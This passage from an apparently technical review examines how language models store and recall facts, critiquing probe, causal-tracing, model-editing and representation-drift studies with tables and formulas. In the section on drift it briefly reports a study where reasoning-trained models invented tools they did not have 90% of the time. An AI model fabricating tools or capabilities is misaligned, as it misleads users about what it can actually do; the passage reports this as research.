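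The neurons were selected for changing similarity, so the effect on answers is more informative than the effect on similarity. The questions were trivia that Llama 3 could at least partly answer, with F1 (word overlap with the reference answer, where 1 is perfect) above 0.5.

| Language | F1 before | Change, selected neurons off | Change, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
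| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

The selected neurons clearly matter for answering, and Tezuka and Inoue conclude that the model needs to reach the shared region to reason. Differences between languages complicate this conclusion. After the intervention, Dutch and Italian kept more of their similarity to English than Japanese and Korean did, which the paper attributes to their initial closeness to English. Yet Dutch and Italian lost far more of their correct answers. If leaving the shared region caused the errors, Japanese and Korean should have lost more. The neurons may also have another function that answering in Dutch and Italian depends on, or the Japanese and Korean questions that passed the 0.5 threshold may be easier to answer without them. Switching off the same neurons while the model answers in English, where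 no translation into a shared region should be necessary, would help distinguish these explanations.

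## Do probes and interventions confirm that the information is known and used?

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and its hidden state at "is" changes direction sharply at layer 20. A probe can test whether the answer is readable from the hidden state at that layer, and an intervention can test whether the completion depends on that state. Both methods often succeed in the middle layers of language models, but they can succeed at different layers for the same fact, and researchers disagree about what the probes detect.

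### Where the answer becomes readable

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) looked for answers in the vector at the last token of the subject's name. In their theory, this vector is a sum of components, one for each fact about the subject, and a feed-forward network selects the component that answers the question. The vector at "France" would include components for Paris, the euro and the French language. They prove that a one-layer model can store $R$ facts about each of $N$ subjects this way, with vector width growing only in proportion to $R\log N$.

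Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. The researchers froze one of these models, invented new random facts and recomputed only the subjects' vectors to encode them. The model then answered many questions about the new facts correctly. Its feed-forward part had therefore learned a general way to select an answer rather than a lookup table of particular facts.

For five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the evidence comes only from probes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe for each relation, such as birthplace, on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the rest. The probe predicted the first token of the answer from the whole vocabulary. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right token ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts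 about films. The best layer was usually 50 to 80% of the way through the model.

The result for people needs some caution because the probe already scored 0.44 at layer 0, where the vector contains information only from the last token of the name. A surname, or even the end of one, is often enough to guess someone's native language or country of birth. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore better evidence of recall than the 0.69 itself. Some of that rise could still come from guessing, since a full name gives a better clue than a surname alone. Invented names with the same national associations would be a useful control.

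Accuracy rose gradually through the middle layers and then levelled off. This suggests that the model recalls each fact over several layers, though average accuracy over many facts would also rise gradually if the model recalled each one abruptly at a different layer.

### Telling known facts from unknown ones

Other probes test whether the model has an answer, without reading the answer itself. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models questions in Arabic and English about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right and unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93% of the facts were unknown.

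For three of the models, a linear probe was trained on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The probe used 5,000 facts. Half were known, and for the other half the model gave no right answer in eight tries.

| Model | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.953 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 33 of 48 | 0.923 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 of 60 | 0.890 |

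Question length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity, measured by page views, gave at most 0.60, so neither could explain most of the result. When Aijaz and colleagues matched the known and unknown questions for length, the score for Gemma-4-31B fell from 0.890 to 0.831, so length had some influence. They did not match the questions for popularity.

Another of their controls, a layer 0 probe that scored about 0.5, does not rule out surface features of the question. Every prompt ends with the same chat template marker, so the layer 0 vector at that position is identical for every question and no probe could do better than chance.

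The controls also don't account for question type. A model can often guess which country a town is in but can rarely guess the year a poet was born. A probe that detected only the question type could therefore still do well, so the known and unknown facts should also be matched by question type. The probe's task was also easier than it would be in practice, because the test left out facts that the models got right only some of the time.

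Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the models have no sizable store of knowledge that they fail to express. They point out that the models never gave a right answer in eight samples for 91 to 98% of the unknown facts, and that the probe detects them as unknown. The probe adds little independent support, since the researchers trained it on labels from the same sampled answers. Eight samples may also be too few to support their conclusion.

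### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. They then added the true answer to the list and had their probe score every candidate. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

Chance would explain only a small part of this if there were many candidates. With 100 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the true answer first in about 1 in 101 cases, or roughly 0.6% of all questions. Chance matters more for questions with only a few distinct wrong answers.

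In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

The probe in this example reads the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer, so it tests whether the model recognizes a correct answer. A high score for "Volvo Buses" doesn't show that the answer could be decoded from the hidden state after the question alone. Similarly, a hidden state may distinguish "Paris" from "London" when both are supplied without ever leading the model to produce "Paris".

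The estimate of how much knowledge is hidden also depends on how one measures expressed knowledge. The best method based on output probabilities was to show the model an answer, ask whether it was correct and measure the probability of "True". This did better than the probability of generating the answer in every test, and it accounts for much of the relatively small gap of 14% in Llama. The model can therefore express some knowledge that seems hidden when it is asked in a different way. A better way of asking could shrink the 40% average gap further.

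Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised the models' average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% for their usual answers to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer whenever it was missing from the samples raised accuracy to 32.0%. This further gain comes from correct answers that the probe ranks highest but the models practically never generate.

### Do the probes detect anything private to the model?

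A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting easy questions. If so, another model's hidden states should predict its correctness just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained one probe to predict its correctness from its own hidden states, and others to predict it from the states of the other two models and of a model built for comparing texts.

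On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Any sign in Llama's states that Llama will succeed therefore usually predicts Qwen's success too, which could hide information that only Qwen's states contain.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a model's own states now predicted better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. This advantage appeared roughly 25 to 40% of the way through the probed layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that each model retrieves facts from its own memory. On maths problems there was no advantage at any depth, and on GSM1K, a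 set of grade-school problems, other models' states usually predicted better.

The advantage for facts is statistically reliable but tiny in practice. The probes' scores can be calculated from the differences and percentages reported for a version of the test that also included the larger Qwen-3-32B. On the TriviaQA questions where models disagreed, probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer, so they could barely predict which questions the model would get right.

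The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If Llama's state indicates that Llama will answer correctly, that signal misleads the outside probe about Qwen on every question that Llama gets right and Qwen gets wrong. This makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret, but its existence is easier to defend, because the signal could mislead the outside probe only if Llama's states contained information about Llama's own success.

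### Recall or truth?

Information about whether a model is recalling something it learned does not necessarily show whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, separate two kinds of factual error by how far the output relies on the representation of the subject. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace has probably used something it learned about Obama, who has strong ties to the city. They call this an associated hallucination. A model that answers Tokyo probably hasn't used anything it learned about him, and they call this an unassociated hallucination.

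For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's state distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of about 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral-7B, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.63.

Similarity between hidden states followed the same pattern. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, the last-token states of different prompts had an average cosine of about 0.9, whether the answers were right or wrong. By layer 25, the average had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. The larger drop therefore seems to show that information about a particular subject has reached the last token, but it does not show that the answer is true.

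Cheang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that hidden states encode patterns of recall and not truthfulness, since 0.69 and 0.63 are still above chance. Part of the result also follows from how they sorted the errors. They call an error associated when the model relied on the subject to produce it. The model also relies on the subject for correct answers, so any probe that detects this reliance should struggle to tell associated errors from correct answers.

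Their best reply is that the probes lost most of their accuracy after this sorting, which a general signal of truth should survive. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes, but they were more common for popular subjects, rising from 1% of answers about the least popular subjects to 14% of answers about highly popular ones.

The best counterargument comes from ranking answers to the same question. Subject popularity and question difficulty are the same for every answer, so they can't explain why the Gekhman probe ranked Volvo above BMW. BMW also looks like an associated error, because the model presumably chose it for its connection with "B58". Repeating the ranking test on the errors that Cheang and colleagues labelled as associated would test their conclusion directly.

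The evidence that hidden states reflect recall is stronger than the evidence that they reflect truth. Recall would also explain why a model's own states help with facts but not with maths, because models learn different facts, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem itself.

### Tracing a fact through the model

None of these probe results shows that an answer depends on the information the probe reads. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an influential way to test this, called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", it works as follows:

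1. Run the prompt normally and save every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved hidden state and let the model continue from there.

The effect of that state is the amount of probability it recovers:

$$\text{indirect effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

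Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers store facts and recall them when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

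They tested this by editing the model. Their method, ROME, treats a feed-forward weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is a vector that represents the subject, such as the Space Needle. The method searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model place the tower in Paris, then finds new weights $\hat W$ that satisfy

$$\hat W k_*=v_*$$

while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to confirm that the method had found where the facts were.

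A year later, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) divided recall into several stages in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They stopped the last token from attending to the subject's tokens, nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five at a time in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which contains the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, with the greatest effect at earlier layers.

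Geva and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last token of the subject's name. By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Feed-forward sublayers in the early layers supplied most of this information. Attention in the upper layers then extracted the requested attribute in about 70% of predictions.

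In this account, early layers would add Paris to the vector at "France", along with much else about the country. Next, the relation "capital of" would reach the last token, and a later attention head would use it to pick out Paris. The weights of such heads often encode links between subjects and their attributes, so facts may not be stored only in the feed-forward parts. A single "layer of recall" would be hard to identify in such a process.

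### Edits succeed in many places

In GPT-J, causal tracing barely helps predict how well editing a fact will work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts to see whether editing works best at the layers where tracing gives the strongest effect, as it should if tracing finds where the model stores a fact. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

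Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The edited layer then explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average across all the combinations, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

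One suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough signal from layer 6 can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit at layer 6 shows that later layers respond to what that layer writes, but the original fact may have come from elsewhere.

The edit may also change only part of what knowing the fact involves. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) describes a ROME edit that makes GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". Such edits scored much lower on tests of symmetry and synonymy than on the edited statement. The paper concludes that the edits alter an association between particular tokens.

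*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether Alpaca-7B answers truthfully. Earlier work had used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model more truthful, and the 2025 study confirmed that the same method worked much less well at 16 random heads.

That comparison was misleading. The added vector came from the same data as the probe, so heads where the probe did badly probably received a poor vector. When the researchers trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked as well as the located ones, and both came close to the result of fine-tuning weights throughout the attention layers. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective, none of which had high probe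 accuracy.

Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so the result may not carry over to a single fact such as the capital of France. The result does show that a trained edit can create an effect at a place that had no special role before. Copying an existing state is better evidence, because it adds nothing that the model didn't produce. Zahedi and colleagues replaced the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" and got "Tokyo", so later layers must already have been using information from that position. But the experiment doesn't identify which weights store the capitals.

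### Why a layer can hold information that it neither stores nor uses

These methods can point to different layers for the same fact. As a simplified example, suppose a model has 32 layers, and the feed-forward weights in layer 8 store the fact about Paris. That layer adds a "Paris" direction to the vector at "France". Attention in layer 20 copies the direction to the vector at "is", and no layer removes it from either position.

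| Test | Where it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Probe for "Paris" at "France" | After layers 8 to 32 |
| Probe for "Paris" at "is" | After layers 20 to 32 |
| Replacing the whole vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" | After layers 0 to 19 |
| Removing only the "Paris" direction at "France" | After layers 8 to 19 |
| Blocking attention from "is" to "France" | Layer 20 |

A probe can read the answer at "France" after layer 15, although that layer neither stores nor uses the fact, because the residual stream carries the information through. The probe can still read it there after layer 20, but no later layer uses it at that position. Replacing the vector at "France" with the one from "Japan" changes the answer to "Tokyo" even after layer 3, before "Paris" is present, because layer 8 then receives "Japan" and supplies "Tokyo". A successful replacement therefore shows that the answer depends on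 something in the vector, which may be the country rather than its capital.

Information can also be readable when the prompt doesn't require it. In "France's capital is" and "France's currency is", the vector at "France" is identical at every layer, because the prompts differ only in later words. If "Paris" is readable there in the first prompt, it is just as readable in the second, where the answer is the euro.

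A little algebra shows when readable information has no effect. Let $h$ be a hidden state and $u$ the direction in which a probe finds the capital. Suppose a later part of the model responds only to $w\cdot h$, where $w$ comes from its weights. Moving the state by an amount $\delta$ along $u$ changes that response by

$$w\cdot(h+\delta u)-w\cdot h=\delta\,(w\cdot u)$$

If $u$ is at right angles to $w$, the change is zero, so this part of the model can't respond to the capital even if the probe can read it perfectly. Real layers also rescale their input, which complicates the calculation but doesn't change the basic point.

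An intervention can have no effect even when the model uses the information. If layers 8 and 12 both supplied "Paris", removing one contribution could leave the answer unchanged. A researcher who suspects that layer 20 supplies the capital at "is" could first check that the capital becomes readable there only after that layer. They could then remove the relevant part of the layer's update, both alone and together with other likely sources. If this made "Paris" less likely but left answers about France's currency intact, it would be much stronger evidence for layer 20's role than a change in the hidden state's direction.

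## What does representation drift during training show about knowledge gained or lost?

Suppose a developer trains a finished model on new material, runs "The capital of France is" through the old and new checkpoints, and finds that the hidden state at "is" after layer 20 has changed. The model may have lost the fact that Paris is the capital, learned a new style of answering, or come to represent the same fact along a different direction. Some studies find that models forget more when their hidden states drift further, while others find large drift with little or no loss. The results differ partly because the studies measured drift in different ways and on different inputs.

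### How researchers measure drift

Let $h_0(x)$ be the hidden state for input $x$ before training, and $h_t(x)$ the state at the same token and layer after $t$ steps. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use the cosine distance, $1-\cos(h_0(x),h_t(x))$, averaged over inputs. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, mainly uses the relative distance, which compares the size of the change with the size of the original states:

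$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_x\|h_t(x)-h_0(x)\|^2}{\sum_x\|h_0(x)\|^2}}$$

Both papers give drift as a percentage, but the scales are very different. For a single state, let $\rho$ be its new length divided by its old length, and $c$ the cosine between old and new. Then

$$\frac{\|h_t-h_0\|^2}{\|h_0\|^2}=(\rho-1)^2+2\rho(1-c)$$

If a hidden state vector's length stays the same, a cosine distance of 5% equals a relative distance of 32%, and 11% equals 47%. The 26% relative distance that Wu reports for one way of training equals a cosine distance of only about 3%. So "26% drift" in one paper can be less movement than "5% drift" in another, and neither figure is a percentage of knowledge lost.

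Other measures compare the relations among inputs before and after training. One can compute CKA between the new states and the starting model's states. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, use a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. Kaplan and colleagues also measure the average change in the cosine between every pair of inputs in a set $S$:

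$$\mathrm{NS}=\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{x,x'\in S}\big|\cos(h_t(x),h_t(x'))-\cos(h_0(x),h_0(x'))\big|$$

They call this neighbourhood structure, and 0 means that no pairwise cosine changed.

The four prompts with states (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) show how these measures can disagree.

| Change during training | Cosine distance | Relative distance | CKA | Neighbourhood change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
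| Every state rotates by 27 degrees | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1 | 0 |
| Every state doubles in length | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every state shifts by 3 along the first axis | 0.84 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |
| The first and third prompts swap states | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the swap changes which prompts have similar hidden states. In the other three rows, all the states move together and CKA stays at 1. The shift changes the neighbourhood measure a lot because cosines depend on where the origin is.

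An average drift of 11% could therefore be a 27-degree rotation of the hidden states that leaves every relation among the inputs intact. The model's answers can also stay the same if training adjusts the later layers to match.

### When drift and forgetting went together

Kaplan and colleagues studied why models get familiar facts wrong after fine-tuning on unfamiliar ones. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts that it reliably knew and 8,000 that it did not, then tested it on known facts left out of training. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

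Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier snapshot, prevented most of this loss. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak.

The drift figures come from a separate experiment with 10,000 invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Kaplan and colleagues measured the cosine distance for real, held-out places at the last token of each place's name, in layer 14 of 28.

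| New places and training method | Drift of held-out places | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like, ordinary fine-tuning | about 11% | 10.3 points |
| Random identifiers, ordinary fine-tuning | about 5% | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, self-distillation | about 5% | about 3 points |

Drift reached about 5% in all three runs within the first pass through the data, and rose much higher only with ordinary fine-tuning on name-like places. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the initial 5% to learning the question format and the rest to interference between similar names. If they are right, nearly half of the drift in the run that drifted most had little to do with forgetting.

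The evidence for interference itself is good. In the last layer of the starting model, before it was trained on these facts, random identifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with real cities, and name-like places had 0.71. Two kinds of partly scrambled names fell in between, at 0.58 and 0.64, and caused losses of 3.8 and 7.2 points. With a million new facts, name-like places caused a loss of 39 points, while random identifiers caused a loss of about 4.

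The evidence linking drift to forgetting is weaker, because it comes from three training runs and averages drift over all held-out places. Even in the worst run, the model still recalled about nine in ten of the facts it had known. Comparing the drift of forgotten and remembered places within the same run would be a much stronger test. If "Milan" drifted as far as "Turin" but the model forgot only Milan's country, the amount of drift would not explain the difference.

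Kaplan and colleagues also argue that the held-out places moved relative to one another instead of as a block, because the neighbourhood measure rose to about 0.07 under ordinary fine-tuning and only 0.02 under self-distillation. But a common shift can raise this measure too, as in the toy example. Computing CKA on the same states, or subtracting the mean before taking cosines, would help rule out that explanation.

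Their theory of interference even allows forgetting without drift. It treats the model's store of facts as a memory in which each subject has a vector $k$, its key, and each answer has an output direction $u$. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of any answer $y$ for Milan by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\;k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

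Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction, weighted by the model's current predictions for Bergadena. The more the two keys overlap, the more the step raises Greece's score for Milan. With enough overlap, Greece's score may exceed Italy's. The derivation holds every key fixed, so a change in the weights applied to the hidden state at "Milan" can make the model forget Milan's country even when the hidden state itself stays the same.

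### Does more drift predict more forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as ways to teach Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce supplied answers, while reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and rewards the correct ones. On maths, science questions and tool use, both methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks much more.

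Drift followed the same pattern. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the similarity between the starting model and the trained one, measured with a neighbour-based version of CKA, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The trained models had similar accuracy on the new task, so the gap isn't simply due to one model learning more.

In one study, representation drift predicted forgetting much less well than change in the model's outputs did. The study used a small image network that could classify clothing and then learned to tell odd digits from even ones, with about 500 runs and saved checkpoints per training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities depart from the old ones, computed on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The distance that hidden activations had moved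 explained 52 to 55%, about as much as most measures of change in the weights. For a given amount of activation change, models trained with different methods forgot different amounts.

KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in the language models, but Shenfeld and colleagues compared the full list of predictors only in the image network. They also did not test the neighbour-based score as a predictor there, so a measure of relations among inputs might be a better predictor than raw distance.

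Reinforcement learning does not seem to be essential for reducing forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting when it used the correct labels closest to the image network's existing predictions. This agrees with the self-distillation result, since both methods limit how far the outputs move. Small drift in the hidden states may often be a by-product of that limit.

### Large drift with little or no loss

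Wu's experiment separates drift from performance more clearly. Wu trained a 48-layer Qwen model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, from Northern Sami to Amharic. The model has a large built-in memory table that it looks up by short token sequences. Wu updated the model in three ways: changing only the memory table, training one adapter (a set of small additions to the weights) across all the languages, or training a new adapter for each language and merging it into the model.

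None of the training involved mathematics. The table compares the final models with the starting model on 128 maths problems, using the state that enters the output head at the last token of the prompt. A negative change in loss means the model predicts the reference solutions better.

| What training changed | Relative distance | CKA to start | Change in loss | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
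| Nothing (starting model) | – | – | – | 71 |
| Memory table | 26% | 0.63 | −0.01 | 68 |
| Shared adapter | 97% | 0.37 | −0.10 | 32 |
| Merged adapters | 64% | 0.13 | −0.09 | 94 |

The shared adapter moved the maths hidden states furthest and reduced the loss most, but the number of problems solved fell by more than half.

Most of that drop seems to come from the form of the answers. The grading program could not find a final answer in 96 of the 128 outputs and counted them as wrong. The other 32 were all correct. Among readable answers, the starting model got 71 of 72 right and the merged adapters got 94 of 95. The unreadable answers may have been to harder problems, so mathematical ability could still have changed. But neither the drift nor the overall accuracy shows that the model lost any of that ability.

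On maths problems, CKA ranks the methods differently from relative distance, showing the most change in the merged adapters. On 64 programming problems, the two measures gave the same order. CKA was 0.99 for the memory table, 0.91 for the merged adapters and 0.90 for the shared adapter. Wu points out that CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, which matter here because the output head stayed fixed. A few unusual maths problems may also dominate CKA. For the merged adapters, the median drift across problems was 53%, but drift exceeded 113% for the most affected 5%.

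A fixed output head makes it possible to say exactly when drift in the final state changes an answer. Let $e$ be the change in the state, and let $u_{\text{Paris}}$ and $u_{\text{London}}$ be the head's weights for the two words. Paris's lead over London changes by

$$(u_{\text{Paris}}-u_{\text{London}})\cdot e$$

Suppose the lead over London is 2 and the difference between the two weight vectors has length 1. A drift of length 10 at right angles to that difference leaves the lead at 2, but a drift of length 3 directly against it reduces the lead by 3 and puts London ahead. The size of the drift therefore limits how much the lead can change, and the actual change also depends on the drift's direction.

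Drift was more informative when measured on inputs that tested the knowledge the model might lose. With the memory table, the hidden states for maths inputs barely changed, but the model forgot the languages it had learned roughly as much as it did with the shared adapter. Wu measured how far the hidden states for each language's test words moved between the checkpoint just after the model learned that language and the end of training.

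| What training changed | Drift on learned languages | Rise in loss on them |
|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 39% | 0.31 |
| Shared adapter | 38% | 0.30 |
| Merged adapters | 30% | 0.16 |

Across the 18 combinations of language and method, this drift had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss. In a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.71. Part of the correlation probably comes from differences between languages, since the model had the most further training after the languages it learned first. In four of the six languages, the method with the most drift also had the largest rise in loss. Wu ran the Qwen experiment once, with one order of languages, so these details could change with another run or a different order.

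Comparing only two checkpoints can also hide a lot of movement. With the memory table, each language changed the hidden states, but later changes largely cancelled earlier ones, so drift on the maths problems was 25% after the first language and 26% after the seventh. The squared drift from start to finish was only 15% of the sum of the squared changes for the individual languages.

*DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) reports a small counterexample to the idea that more drift means more knowledge lost, using a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Fine-tuning on maths problems with an extra training objective made the hidden states drift 1.3 to 3.6 times as far as ordinary fine-tuning did, but loss on general text rose less. The differences in loss were only about 0.001, and the main comparison used a single run per method, so the result is better evidence that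 large drift can be harmless than that it protects knowledge.

Drift can also accompany both a gain and a new fault in closely related skills, and a similarity score cannot show which to expect. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason. States for problems like those in the training data stayed stable, while states related to tool use drifted substantially in the early and middle layers. Models trained this way more often invented tools they did not have. When no tool was available, the version trained on tool use invented one 90% of the time, up from 35% before training, but its score on a separate test of calling real tools also rose, from 13.6 to 23.5.

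### Where training changed the model and where drift appears

The layer that drifted most during training does not necessarily hold the new knowledge. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. Each model was fine-tuned for sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, with two datasets per task.

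To find the parts that mattered, they estimated how much the output depended on each connection between components. The estimate multiplies the output's sensitivity to a component's input by how much that input changes when key words in the text are masked. To check the ranking, they replaced the signals through the 400 highest-ranked connections with those from the masked text. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections.

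The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, as measured by CKA between the original and fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues describe internal change and importance as weakly correlated, but they give no layer-by-layer coefficient, so it is hard to say how weak the correlation is.

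We should expect some mismatch between where training changed the model and where drift is largest, because every layer inherits drift from the layers below. Wu's memory table shows how large this effect can be. Training changed only this table, which the model reads at layer 2. Drift on the maths problems was 4% after layer 12, 9% after layer 24, 35% after layer 36 and 36% after layer 48. A researcher who used the largest drift to locate the change would have chosen the end of the model, about 46 layers away from where the table is read.

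Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on one task usually lowered its performance on a very different task, and lowered it more when the two tasks relied on the same connections. When they repeated the training with the shared components frozen, performance on the other task improved in all nine combinations they tested, by 2 to 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. This is evidence that changes to the shared components caused some of the forgetting. The question-answering datasets supply a passage containing the answer, though, so the experiment concerns skills more than stored facts.

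### Does training add facts or improve access to them?

Models trained to reason often recall facts better than ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning improves access to facts the model already holds instead of adding new ones. They support this partly by comparing representation drift on questions with drift on answers.

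Zhang and colleagues wrote a question and a statement for each of 100 medical procedure codes. One question was "What is the description of the medical code 87.15 in ICD9PROC?", and the matching statement gave the description, "contrast radiogram of sinus". They ran both through Qwen2.5-32B and its later versions and compared the hidden states at the final token. For the instruction-tuned version, the average cosine similarity with the original model was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. For a distilled version, trained on another model's written reasoning, the averages were 0.808 and 0.892. Questions drifted more than statements in all the later versions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that training changed how the models process questions and left the stored facts intact.

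The comparison is weak evidence that the model knows a code, because the statement already gives the code's description. A model can represent the words "contrast radiogram of sinus" in the same way before and after training without ever having known which code they belong to. Pairing each code with a wrong description would be a useful control. If the hidden states for these false statements were just as stable, the similarity would reflect the model's reading of the words and not its knowledge of the code.

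Drift measured at the final token is also likely to be larger for questions than for statements, because the model prepares a reply at the end of a question but has no question to answer at the end of a statement. Training in a new answering style should therefore change the hidden state at the end of a question even if access to facts stays the same.

The size of the gap between question drift and statement drift does not follow how well the models recall the codes either. Questions drifted 0.010 further than statements in the instruction-tuned version and 0.084 further in the distilled one, yet the two versions did almost equally well when asked directly, with 37.9% and 37.5% correct on the full set of medical codes.

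Zhang and colleagues have better evidence from behaviour. When they prompted DeepSeek-V3 to work down through the hierarchy of medical codes before answering, its accuracy rose from 54.1% to 71.7%. The related reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, improved only from 77.8% to 79.2%. No weights changed, so the prompt must have helped DeepSeek-V3 use information it already had. Some of the gain could come from working out the most plausible listed answer instead of recalling the exact description.

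In their most direct test, they trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on facts it could not supply when asked, and whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large text collection. They then tested it on facts that were common in that collection but that it had also failed to supply in three attempts. The training and test facts involved different relations, so a model trained on birthplaces, for example, was not tested on birthplaces.

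| Training method | Correct on the test facts |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers | 0.96% |
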